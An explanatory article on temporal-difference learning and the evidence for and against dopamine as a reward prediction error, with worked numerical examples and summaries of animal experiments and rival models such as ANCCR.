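*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) learning with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, but a slow truck holds him up. Ten minutes later he expects to need another 10, and he gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. A Monte Carlo learner waits until he is home, finds that his estimate of 15 minutes was 8 too low, and with a learning rate of ½ raises it by 4. A TD learner corrects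 his estimate while still behind the truck. He now expects the trip from the highway to take 20 minutes, 5 more than he first estimated, so he raises his estimate by half of that, or 2.5 minutes.

Waiting for the full return is sometimes better. In the example with the cue and food, the return from the cue is 0.9 on the first trial, so a Monte Carlo learner would raise the cue's value to 0.45 after that trial and to 0.844 after four, compared with 0.619 for TD. With TD, the food's effect on value moves back only one state per trial, so a cue ten steps before the food would gain no value until the tenth trial.

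TD learning has the advantage when much depends on chance, because an actual return includes the good and bad luck of every later step, which Murphy gives as the reason Monte Carlo estimates vary so much. TD learning also lets the agent reuse what it already knows. If the driver moves to a new office but joins the same highway, he has to learn only the first part of the route, because he already has a good estimate for the rest. TD learning also works for tasks that never end, where an agent that waited for the full return would never learn.

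Eligibility traces combine the two methods. Each state gets a mark of 1 when the agent visits it, and the mark is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When an error δ occurs, the agent changes the value of every marked state by α × δ × the size of its mark. With λ = 0.5 in the example, the cue's mark is 0.45 when the food first arrives, so the cue's value rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.45 = 0.225 on trial 1 instead of starting to rise on trial 2. Setting λ to 0 gives the results in the table, and setting it to 1 raises the cue's value by 0.45 on trial 1, as the Monte Carlo method does.

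Traces may help explain why Thorndike doubted that a cat could learn to open a box when the door opens five hundred seconds after the cat presses the button. If a trace halves every ten seconds, about 3% of it remains after fifty seconds and practically none after five hundred. Bootstrapping would not help much either, because the cat gets no sign during the delay that the door is about to open.

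### Where the estimates go wrong

How accurately a value predicts reward depends on what the state includes. Suppose that a tone always leads to food in one cage and never in another, but the agent's state does not include which cage it is in. The tone then has a single value of about 0.5, which is wrong in both cages. However much experience the agent gets, it will keep making errors of about 0.5 in the first cage and −0.5 in the second.

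Time causes a similar problem. The worked example assumes that the agent can tell the cue from the delay and knows when the food is due. Modellers often give every moment after a cue its own state, as if the animal had a perfect clock, and the predicted value then climbs until the food arrives. If a single state covers a long cue, the prediction hardly changes while the cue is on. Many animals respond more strongly as the expected moment approaches, so their brains must track time somehow, though surely not perfectly.

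Even with a good description of the state, stored values can be out of date. A value of 0.9 for the cue summarizes past rewards but doesn't record what they were. Suppose a rat learns this value, then eats the same food somewhere else and becomes ill, so the food is now worth nothing to it. When the rat next meets the cue, the cue's value is still 0.9. As Dudhabhate and Costa explain, the basic TD model updates values only from changes that the agent experiences directly. The rat would have to go through the cue, the delay and the worthless food again, and even then the cue's value would start to fall only on the second trial. An agent that knew which food the cue led to could work out the new value beforehand by planning with a model. The same problem arises after an ordinary meal, which also changes what food is worth to an animal.

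A third problem arises when there are too many states to store a separate value for each. A chess program, for example, will never encounter most possible positions, so it needs a formula that estimates a position's value from its features. The formula might be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Changing a weight to correct the value of one state also changes the values of other states, including the value of the next state, which the agent uses to make the correction.

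A case with a single weight, w, shows how this can go wrong. The formula gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. No reward ever comes, so the correct value of w is 0. With γ = 0.9, the error in moving from the first state to the second is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. If w starts at 1 and α is 0.1, the agent raises w by 8%, to 1.08. But this also raises the value of the next state, so the error grows. After 100 such corrections, w is about 2,200. If the agent also learned from what happens after the second state, those corrections would outweigh the others and bring w back toward 0. The values keep growing because the agent learns only from the first step. This can happen when it learns about one policy from experience gathered under another.

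Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, an approximate formula and experience from a different policy the deadly triad. One remedy, adjusting all the values to minimize the squared TD errors, is stable but can give wrong answers. Suppose a cue leads half the time to a green light, which always brings a reward of 1, and half the time to a red light, which never brings a reward. Without discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for the cue, 1 for green and 0 for red, and the average squared TD error is 1/8. Changing green to 0.75 and red to 0.25 reduces that average to 1/16, even though both values are now wrong.

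Murphy's December 2025 survey lists several better remedies for systems that use neural networks. One is the target network, a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while and supplies the value of the next state, so that the target does not move with every correction. In the example with w and 2w, this would only slow the growth, because w would rise again each time the agent updated the copy. Gradient TD methods instead reduce a different measure of error that does not favor falsely smooth values, but they usually have to learn a second set of weights. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside the network, which makes the values less likely to grow without limit.

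An agent can also avoid the problem by using only full returns, because actual rewards do not change when its estimates do. Murphy notes that this is often much less efficient. Many designers have accepted the risk of bootstrapping, and TD learning has trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level.

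## Dopamine as the prediction error: evidence and circuit

By the mid-1990s, neuroscientists had several reasons to link dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it. Rats press a bar to send current into dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, and often choose this over food or sex. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for a pellet. But these findings are equally consistent with dopamine signaling reward itself or errors in predicting it, because an unexpected pellet would trigger either signal. The two signals should differ only once the animal has learned to expect the pellet.

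### The recordings in monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the TD error with about ten years of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired the burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light, even though no cue marked that moment.

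The TD error is r + γ × V(next) − V(now), and each of these results depends on a different part of it:

| Event | What remains of the TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | r | Burst |
| Light, after training | γ × V(next) | Burst |
| Expected juice | r − V(now), which is 0 | No change |
| Expected juice does not come | −V(now) | Dip |

The neurons stopped responding to the juice, so they were not signalling reward. They also did not stay active from the light until the juice, as they would have if they signalled value.

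The signal depended on exactly when the juice came. When it came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Their firing also dipped at the usual time if the juice was late, but not if it was early. The simplest TD model wrongly predicts a dip in the early case too, because its prediction for the usual time remains in place after the juice has come. The model fits if early juice ends the wait and puts the monkey in a new state in which it expects no more juice.

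The same neurons fired when a monkey touched a small piece of apple, much as they did in response to juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce this burst. New and surprising objects did, but usually only the first few times. Each type of response appeared in only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

A signal that is the same for apple and juice resembles the single number in the TD rule, and like that number, it doesn't identify the reward. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an agent learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, so other parts of the brain must keep track of what the reward was. The model also treats a neuron's firing rate as the error added to a steady background rate. Since the firing rate cannot fall below zero, the neuron has more room to signal good surprises than bad ones.

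Researchers have since found the same pattern in other species and with other ways of measuring dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa call it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

### From correlation to cause

The neurons could follow the TD error without contributing to learning. To test whether they contribute, an experimenter has to produce the burst artificially when the animal would otherwise learn nothing, as in Kamin's blocking procedure. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) did this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* using optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons so that light from an implanted fibre makes them fire.

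The rats first learned over about two weeks that a sound meant they could get sugar water from a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. In one group, the experimenters used light pulses in the brain to stimulate dopamine neurons in the VTA for a second each time the sugar water came. A second group got the same stimulation between trials. A third group got the light pulses at the same time as the first group but lacked the gene needed for light to activate the neurons.

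A day later, the experimenters turned on the flashing light without sugar water or stimulation. On the first trial, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either of the other groups. The artificial burst had therefore caused learning, as a stronger shock had in Kamin's experiment, and its timing mattered. But the effect was not very robust. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

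Steinberg and colleagues then tried to cancel a negative error. They trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, replaced it with plain water, and stimulated the dopamine neurons whenever the rats got the water. The control rats soon lost interest, but the stimulated rats kept going to the port. The same happened in a second test with no liquid, although the rats did not respond as much as they had before. In both tests, the stimulated rats were still quicker than the controls to go to the port the next day, without stimulation.

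Reducing dopamine activity has the opposite effect. Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016) found in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors* that short pauses in firing at the time of a reward have the same effects as disappointment, even though the reward is present. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, rodents also change their behavior to reduce this inhibition, just as they repeat actions that excite the neurons.

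These experiments concern dopamine at the time of the reward. The burst at a trained cue is harder to interpret, because it could be an error (things have just improved) or the cue's value (food is coming). Briefly silencing the neurons in rats as the trained cue begins does not weaken blocking, so the rats still fail to learn about a second cue added to the first. If the burst were the cue's value, silencing it should have stopped the rats from expecting the food, and the surprise of getting it should have made them learn about the added cue. The same silencing does prevent second-order conditioning, in which an earlier cue gains value because it leads to the trained one. Both results fit an error signal.

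### Error or added worth

Stimulating dopamine neurons might have undone blocking simply by making the sugar water better, so that the rats got more than they expected. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by giving rats two flavours of sugar water and stimulating their dopamine neurons while they drank one of them. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This is evidence against the explanation, but it is indirect because it comes from a different task.

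Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the two explanations within the blocking procedure. They stimulated the neurons in both stages, first when cue A led to food and again when A and a new cue, X, led to the same food. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the stimulation acts as extra reward worth 0.5. Cue A should then come to predict 1.5. When X appears, the rat should get the 1.5 it expects, so the error is 0 and it should learn nothing about X. If the stimulation instead forces the error signal to be positive, the rat can't learn to expect it and should learn about X.

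The rats learned about X. They spent as much time at the food port during X as during Z, a comparison cue that they had learned about in the normal way. Three control groups showed blocking. One had no working light-sensitive protein, one received stimulation only between trials, and one received stimulation with the food that followed Z. If stimulation made food better, the third group should have responded to Z more than the others did, but it didn't. The experiment used 36 rats.

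The prediction for X depends on how strong the stimulation is. In the error model that Usypchuk and colleagues simulated, stimulation of strength n, between 0 and 1, gives

error = (1 − n) × ordinary TD error + n

At full strength the error is always 1. At half strength, A's value would stop rising at 2, where the food is 1 less than expected and the error is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 = 0. The rats would then learn nothing about X, as in the added-worth model, so a failure to learn would have fit both models. The rats did learn about X, which is hard to explain with the added-worth model. That model could still explain the result if the rats needed more than the 96 stimulated trials of the first stage to learn to expect the stimulation.

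The paper appears to be an early version of a study that *Current Biology* published in 2025. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) agreed in a commentary in the same journal, *Dopamine and learning*, that dopamine drives learning by generating an error and not simply by making the reward seem better.

If a dopamine burst follows each press of a bar, a rat's estimate of the value of pressing rises each time, whether or not the rat enjoys anything. Usypchuk and colleagues think this could explain why rats in older electrode experiments worked so hard for stimulation that has no worth. They allow, however, that stimulation may act as a reward when the animal has to work for it, and that some dopamine neurons may signal rewards and others errors. Some researchers explain addiction in a similar way. If a drug produces a dopamine signal that no prediction can cancel, the value of whatever leads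 to the drug would keep growing. Dudhabhate and Costa mention this idea but note that it is still disputed.

What the rats learn from the error is a separate question. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulation helped rats learn which event follows which, without giving the cues any value of their own.

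### A circuit that computes the difference

Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to use a TD error. It would need a measure of reward, a measure of how predicted value changes from one moment to the next, a place to add the two, and a way to send the result to the cells that store the predictions. For decades nobody knew how the brain measured the change in value. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a circuit in mice that measures it.

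A natural reward such as water sets off learning in many parts of the brain at once, which makes it hard to say where any one signal comes from. The researchers therefore used light instead of water, stimulating dopamine fibres in the lateral (outer) part of the nucleus accumbens. They adjusted the light until it released about as much dopamine as a drop of water did. The stimulation followed one odour on three trials out of four and never followed a second odour.

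During training, dopamine in five mice began to behave like a TD error. It rose at the odour, dipped when the stimulation did not come, and responded less to stimulation that the odour predicted than to stimulation without warning. Three control mice, whose fibres did not react to the light, showed none of these changes. So pairing an odour with a burst of dopamine in one small area was enough to produce all three changes.

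Campbell and colleagues next looked for the stored value in the striatum, where most neurons carry one of two dopamine receptors, D1 or D2. They recorded D1 neurons in seven mice and D2 neurons in six. The D1 neurons' response to the odour grew with training, while the D2 neurons' response did not. The D1 neurons also did not respond to the dopamine stimulation itself. This pattern is expected of neurons that encode value, because a value predicts a reward but does not signal its arrival.

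The last step was to find out how a steady prediction in the D1 neurons becomes a brief burst or dip in the dopamine neurons. The researchers stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had received no training, using seven patterns. Two were pulses lasting one or two seconds, two were ramps that sped up or slowed down, and three were three-second pulses of different strengths. Suppose one of these pulses raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, holds it there for two more steps and drops it back to 0, with no reward at any point. With γ = 0.9, the errors are:

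| Change in value | γ × V(next) − V(now) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 to 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 to 0 | −1 |

The dopamine response had the same shape. It rose when the stimulation began, fell slightly below normal while the stimulation continued, and dipped sharply when it stopped. A circuit that measured only the change in value would not produce the small negative response during the stimulation. The TD error is slightly negative there because an agent that discounts the future expects value to rise as a reward gets closer, and this reward stays equally far away. The negative response grew with the strength of the stimulation in the mice, as it does in the formula.

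Each pulse of D1 activity quickly increased the activity of the dopamine neurons, then decreased it after a delay. The dopamine signal therefore reflected current D1 activity minus D1 activity a little earlier. A mathematical model with this one subtraction predicted dopamine release from D1 activity with an R² of 0.81, meaning that it accounted for 81% of the variation in data not used to build it. For the firing of single dopamine neurons, the R² was 0.69. A model without the subtraction did worse, and models with several subtractions did no better.

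D1 neurons inhibit the cells they connect to, yet the dopamine neurons first responded with a burst. The most likely explanation is that the D1 neurons inhibit other inhibitory cells, which frees the dopamine neurons to fire. The delayed negative effect may come through a different pathway, but Campbell and colleagues did not identify either pathway.

The balance between the positive and negative effects also determines the discount factor, γ. If the negative effect is larger, a steady prediction produces a larger negative error and γ is lower. The team estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 4%. Mice will wait longer than that for water, so this number cannot fully describe their patience, but it may help explain why some animals are more impatient than others.

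Another experiment tested the circuit with real water. Mice learned to expect water after an odour, and then received a drug that silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens. Their dopamine response to the odour became smaller and their response to the expected water became much larger, while their response to unexpected water stayed the same. The TD error should change in this way if V is missing, because the odour no longer raises the predicted reward and the water is a surprise again.

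This test is the closest to ordinary learning of all the evidence in the study. In the mice that trained with stimulation instead of water, the burst at the odour and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. That may be because the stimulation was confined to one small area on one side of the brain, or a natural reward contributes something that stimulation does not. The mice moved their faces more in anticipation after the odour that predicted stimulation, but they had no choices to make. The neuroscientist Kauê Costa suggests in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that a change in the animals' choices would be stronger evidence that this circuit is enough for learning. Costa also points out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have taken part. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory of dopamine,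 told Mesa that the results do not completely rule out his theory.

Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, noted that the source of a reward's value is also still unclear. The circuit supplies γ × V(next) − V(now), but r has to come from somewhere else. In the experiment, the researchers used a laser to supply r.

### What many neurons can learn that one cannot

So far the error has been a single number that all the neurons share. An agent that learns from this error learns only the average reward. Suppose one cue always brings 5 drops of water and another brings either 0 or 10, with equal chances. The average is 5 for both, so the agent cannot tell the safe cue from the risky one.

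An agent can tell the two cues apart if it learns two predictions for each. The optimistic prediction moves three times as far after a good surprise as after an equally large bad one, and the pessimistic prediction does the reverse. For the safe cue, both settle at 5. For the risky cue, the optimistic prediction settles at 7.5, where a gain of 2.5 counted three times balances a loss of 7.5 counted once, and the pessimistic one settles at 2.5. An animal that will die with fewer than 4 drops needs to distinguish the safe cue from the risky one. With more predictions, each with its own degree of optimism, the agent can learn roughly how likely every amount is.

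Computer scientists developed this method, distributional reinforcement learning, for artificial agents. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Will Dabney and colleagues looked for it in the dopamine neurons of mice that received water drops of seven different sizes at random. The neurons switched from a dip to a burst at different drop sizes, whereas neurons that shared one prediction should all switch at about the same size. Some fired a burst at fairly small drops, and others still dipped at drops that were larger than average. In the example, a reward of 5 after the risky cue would likewise be 2.5 more than the pessimistic prediction and 2.5 less than the optimistic one.

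Neurons could have different switching points simply because some are more excitable than others, but the theory also predicts which neurons should have higher ones. Neurons that respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones should need a larger reward before they switch, because their predictions have become optimistic. Dabney and colleagues found this relationship too.

Neurons can also differ in how steeply they discount the future. Suppose one cue brings 1 drop after one second and another brings 2 drops after two seconds. With γ = 0.5 per second, both cues are worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 0.9 and the second 1.62. An agent that keeps both values for each cue can tell the cues apart and work out the delay. The ratio of the value at γ = 0.9 to the value at γ = 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.8 with each second of delay, so a ratio of 1.8 means one second and a ratio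 of 3.24 means two. If the agent knows it will have to flee in a second and a half, it can then ignore the second cue without any new learning.

In 2025 Paul Masset, Alexandre Pouget, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported such differences in the dopamine neurons of mice. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*, some neurons respond mainly to rewards expected within seconds and others to rewards further off. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in a second, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell rather than the task. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues found may explain these differences, because the balance of positive and negative effects could vary from one dopamine neuron to the next.

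A mixture of discount factors might also explain why people and animals discount steeply over the first moments of a delay and more gently after that, which no single γ can reproduce. With the two discount factors in the example, the average value of a drop is 1 now, 0.70 after one second, 0.53 after two and about 0.43 after three. An animal with these values would choose 1 drop now over 1.35 drops one second later (1 against 0.95). If both were delayed by two more seconds, it would choose the larger amount (0.58 against 0.53). With a single discount factor, the extra delay would reduce both values in the same proportion, so the animal's preference would stay the same.

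Also in 2025, Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined the two ideas by proposing that dopamine neurons differ in their sensitivity to both the delay and the amount of reward. Together, the neurons could then learn how much reward is likely at each time. Measurements of the discount factors still differ, though. Campbell and colleagues put the typical figure at 0.56 per second in the work of Masset's team, which is close to their own figure, but at about 0.9 in the work of Sousa's team. A reward five seconds away would keep about 6% of its value at the first rate and 59% at the second.

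## Findings that challenge the prediction-error account, and its rivals

Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues proposed a rival theory in which an animal can learn what predicts food by looking back after it finds some. Animals constantly encounter sights and sounds, most of which lead to nothing, so predicting what will follow each one takes a lot of work. Food is rarer, and an animal that has just found some can search its memory for what came before it. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents this idea as a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

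### Learning by looking back

Some events, such as food, matter to an animal without any learning. When one occurs, the animal in the model checks whether a cue has come before such events more often than chance would explain. It then turns this backward-looking figure into a forward-looking one with Bayes' rule:

chance of food after the tone = chance that a tone came before food × (rate of food ÷ rate of tones)

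Suppose a tone sounds 20 times in an hour and food comes 10 times, always after a tone. The backward probability, that a tone came before food, is 1. Food is half as frequent as the tone, so the forward probability, that food will follow a tone, is 0.5. The model measures each probability against chance and combines them into a single strength for the link between tone and food. Once this strength passes a threshold, the animal treats the tone as a cause of food. The tone then matters in itself, and the animal starts to look for the tone's causes too. In this account, dopamine signals how much the current event matters, minus whatever a known cause already explains.

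Because of this subtraction, food that follows a trained tone produces a smaller response than unexpected food, just as it would if the response were a TD error. In simulations, ANCCR also reproduces blocking, unblocking and overexpectation, so the classic experiments can't distinguish between the two models.

Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the models make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average, while a sensor measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. Under TD learning, the first drop is a complete surprise and later drops are slightly less surprising, because the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. If a drop is worth 1 and comes with a probability of 1/12 each second, and γ is 0.9 per second, waiting comes to be worth 0.83. The error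 at each drop then falls from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.83 − 0.83 = 0.92. ANCCR predicts a rise instead. In that model, the dopamine response depends on the difference between two running averages of the sugar rate, one that the animal takes at each drop and one that it takes all the time. Both start near zero in a mouse that has never had sugar, so the difference is small at first.

The dopamine response rose in every mouse. Jeong and colleagues rule out the explanation that the mice were slow to discover that sugar is good, because they had licked eagerly from the first drop. But eager licking shows only that the sugar had some value from the start. A defender of TD learning could still suppose that the reward, r, grew as the mice got used to the sugar.

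That defence doesn't help with two of the other tests. In one, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone began, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. With γ = 0.9 per second, the tone's value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon changed when they licked, but their dopamine response to the tone didn't change significantly. In the other, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar came. TD learning predicts that the mice would learn nothing, because the errors that would give the cues value are missing. But every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine.

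### Extra rewards, with and without warning

A cue loses much of its effect if the outcome becomes common without it, a change psychologists call contingency degradation. When Jeong and colleagues added sugar at random times between trials, the dopamine response to a trained cue shrank, although sugar still followed the cue every time. A TD model that covers only the seconds from cue to reward cannot explain this, since nothing in those seconds has changed.

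In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with a control. They taught 30 mice that odour A led to water three times in four and that odour B never did. Odour A came on 40% of trials and odour B on 20%, and nothing happened on the rest. For one group, they then replaced the empty trials with ones that delivered water three times in four, without warning. Another group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

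A simple measure of contingency is the chance of water on trials with odour A minus the chance on trials without it. In both groups it fell from 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The mice that got unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it dropped. The mice that got announced water licked as much as before, though their dopamine response also fell by a smaller amount. Both groups drank the same amount, so reduced thirst does not explain why the mice with unannounced water licked less.

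TD learning can explain the difference if waiting for the next trial counts as a state with its own value. The error when odour A appears is γ × V(next) − V(now), where V(now) is the value of waiting. Unannounced water can come at any moment, which raises the value of waiting and makes the error smaller. Announced water adds less to the value of waiting because it is always further off. If it comes three seconds after odour C and γ is 0.8 per second, it counts for only 0.8³, or about half, as much as unannounced water.

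A mouse cannot know exactly how much of the wait is left. Qian and colleagues therefore modelled the wait as two states, an early one and one in which the next trial is about to start, with the mouse growing more confident over time that it has reached the later state. The mice's licking fits this model. Odour B meant that no water would come for about ten seconds. Mice that were getting unannounced water stopped licking when they smelled odour B, then gradually started again.

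ANCCR explains these results less well. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups. The problem lies in the model's first step rather than its settings. That step compares what came before a reward with how common each event is on average, and these figures are almost the same whether or not odour C signals the water.

Jeong and colleagues had already objected that this kind of defence makes TD learning impossible to refute, because nobody can observe which states an animal uses, so a defender can choose states that fit the data. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained small artificial neural networks on the same sequences of odours and water, using only the TD error to correct them and without giving them a list of states. The networks developed activity much like states for the early and late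 parts of the wait, and their errors matched the dopamine responses.

### The time between rewards

In Burke, Taylor and colleagues' *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), which comes from Namboodiri's laboratory, thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got sugar water about a second later. The groups differed only in how long they waited for the next tone. The experimenters counted how many trials it took before a mouse began to lick in response to the tone:

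| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 94 | 1.6 hours |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 1.4 hours |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 3.6 hours |

When trials were up to ten minutes apart, the number of trials hardly affected the total time mice took to learn. A mouse given a tenth as many trials learned ten times as much from each one and began to lick after the same total time. Dopamine followed the same rule. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials when they were one minute apart and after 3.6 when they were ten minutes apart. The rule failed when trials were one hour apart, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials. The rule also held for fear learning. Mice with three times as long between electric shocks needed a third as many shocks to learn to freeze at the cue.

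A fixed learning rate does not predict that 5 pairings of a tone with sugar can teach about as much as 50. If sugar has a value of 1, the tone starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.02, the tone's value is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64 after 50 pairings, but only 0.10 after 5. Reaching about the same value in 5 pairings takes a learning rate about ten times as high (α = 0.2 gives 0.67).

In ANCCR, the higher learning rate for rarer rewards follows from Bayes' rule. The animal updates its estimate of the chance that a tone came before food only when food arrives, but it updates its estimates of the overall rates of tones and food continuously. Bayes' rule combines these estimates, which makes sense only if they cover the same period. If that period is an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the first estimate when there are 60 rewards, and about a sixth when there are 6.

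Burke and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given 50, so the advantage did not come from having few rewards in a day. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help significantly either. In another group, sugar followed only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of 94.

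The type of reward also matters. Some mice on the ten-minute schedule also got two unannounced drinks of chocolate milk between trials. If every reward counted, they should have needed about 27 trials to learn about the sugar. If only sugar counted, they should have needed between 8 and 9. They needed 12, so the mice learned about the two drinks mostly separately.

Defenders of TD learning could modify the model in a few ways. One is to make the value of waiting fall during a long gap without food, so that the next tone is a bigger improvement. Burke and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, but it still needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart. Another is to make α increase with the time between rewards. This fitted the behaviour much better, though not as well as ANCCR, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. Burke and colleagues call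 this change ad hoc because TD learning makes corrections at every moment, and nothing in it explains why the time between rewards in particular should set the learning rate.

A variable learning rate is a plausible assumption. Simoens, Verguts and colleagues (2026) found in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* that people adjust theirs both quickly and slowly. But a defender of the prediction-error account would still have to explain why the adjustment in mice is almost exactly proportional, and why chocolate milk has so little effect.

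The dopamine dips in the group that got sugar half the time pose a separate problem, because they appeared later in training than a TD model predicts. In the earlier worked example of a cue, a delay and then food, the delay has a value of 0.5 after one trial, while the cue's value hasn't changed. Withholding the food should therefore start to produce a negative error earlier in training than the cue starts to produce a positive one. In these mice, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, but the dip appeared only after about 107. Burke and colleagues allow that a TD model could fit if animals first learned that food is coming and only later learned when.

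### Why dopamine climbs toward a reward the animal expects

When a rat or mouse runs down a familiar track toward food, dopamine in its striatum often rises steadily until the animal arrives. These "ramps" are puzzling because the animal's surroundings predict the rise every time, and a TD error should disappear once it is predictable (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015, *Tamping Ramping*).

Samuel Gershman argued in *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* (2014) that ramps can be prediction errors. Suppose the food is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The correct values of the last four positions on the track are then 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error is 0 at every step. If the animal's values are instead 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which form a more sharply curved (convex) line, the errors grow as the animal nears the food, from 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05 to 0.13 and then 0.2.

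But TD learning would normally correct these values, because each positive error raises the value of the position where it occurs, so something has to keep restoring the curve. Morita and Kato proposed that forgetting does this. If each value fades by 5% between runs, α × δ must replace that 5% to keep the value steady. With α at 0.5, the error therefore settles at a tenth of the value. Because values are higher near the food, the errors are larger there too. Other researchers have suggested that animals are unsure where they are and keep correcting their estimate of their position from what they see along the way.

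Ramps could also represent value itself rather than an error. de Jong (2025) takes this view in *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*. It fits theories in which dopamine motivates an animal as well as teaching it. Naoshige Uchida's group tested the two ideas by teleporting mice in virtual reality. A jump toward the goal should raise value and keep it raised, but it should raise the error only for a moment. Uchida reports in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that forward jumps caused brief rises in dopamine and backward jumps caused brief dips, as expected if dopamine signals an error. When his group simulated the experiment with ANCCR, the model did not produce this pattern.

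Curved values alone do not explain why dopamine ramps appear in some experiments and not in others. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that ramps also depend on the time between trials. Mice heard an eight-second tone and got sugar a second after it ended. The tone's pitch either stayed constant or changed steadily, and a changing pitch indicated how close the sugar was. The average gap between trials was either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed and the gap was short. The ramps appeared on the first day of these conditions and vanished on the first day after they ended, although the mice licked in anticipation under all conditions. In a virtual corridor, ramps also appeared only when the gaps were short.

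Floeder and colleagues had predicted this from ANCCR. An animal that looks back for causes has to decide how far back to look, and it should keep only a short memory when events come quickly. The last part of a changing tone is then more strongly linked to the sugar than the first, so the response grows as the tone goes on. With a long memory, all parts of the tone are linked to the sugar almost equally.

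A model that Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, published in the journal *eLife* explains ramps without giving up the prediction error. The animal in this model has two sets of values. One consists of stored values that it corrects slowly, as in ordinary TD learning. It works out the other quickly from a mental map of where the food is. The map helps to set the target that the animal learns toward, but only the stored value counts as its prediction:

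δ = r + γ × (mix of mapped and stored values of the next position) − stored value of this position

Suppose the mapped values are the correct 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the stored values have reached half of those, and the two are mixed equally. The errors are then 0.18, 0.20 and 0.23. They fall to 0 once the stored values reach the mapped values.

*A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Priestley and Akam compared the model with earlier experiments. In both the animals and the simulation, there is no ramp on the first visit to a new maze, but one appears after a few successes. If the amount of food changes, the ramp changes on the next run, even when the animal takes a different route. A stored value could not change that fast, because the animal has not yet travelled the new route with the new amount of food at its end. The simulated agent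 also learned the correct values faster than an ordinary TD agent, which would give an animal a reason to combine the two systems in this way.

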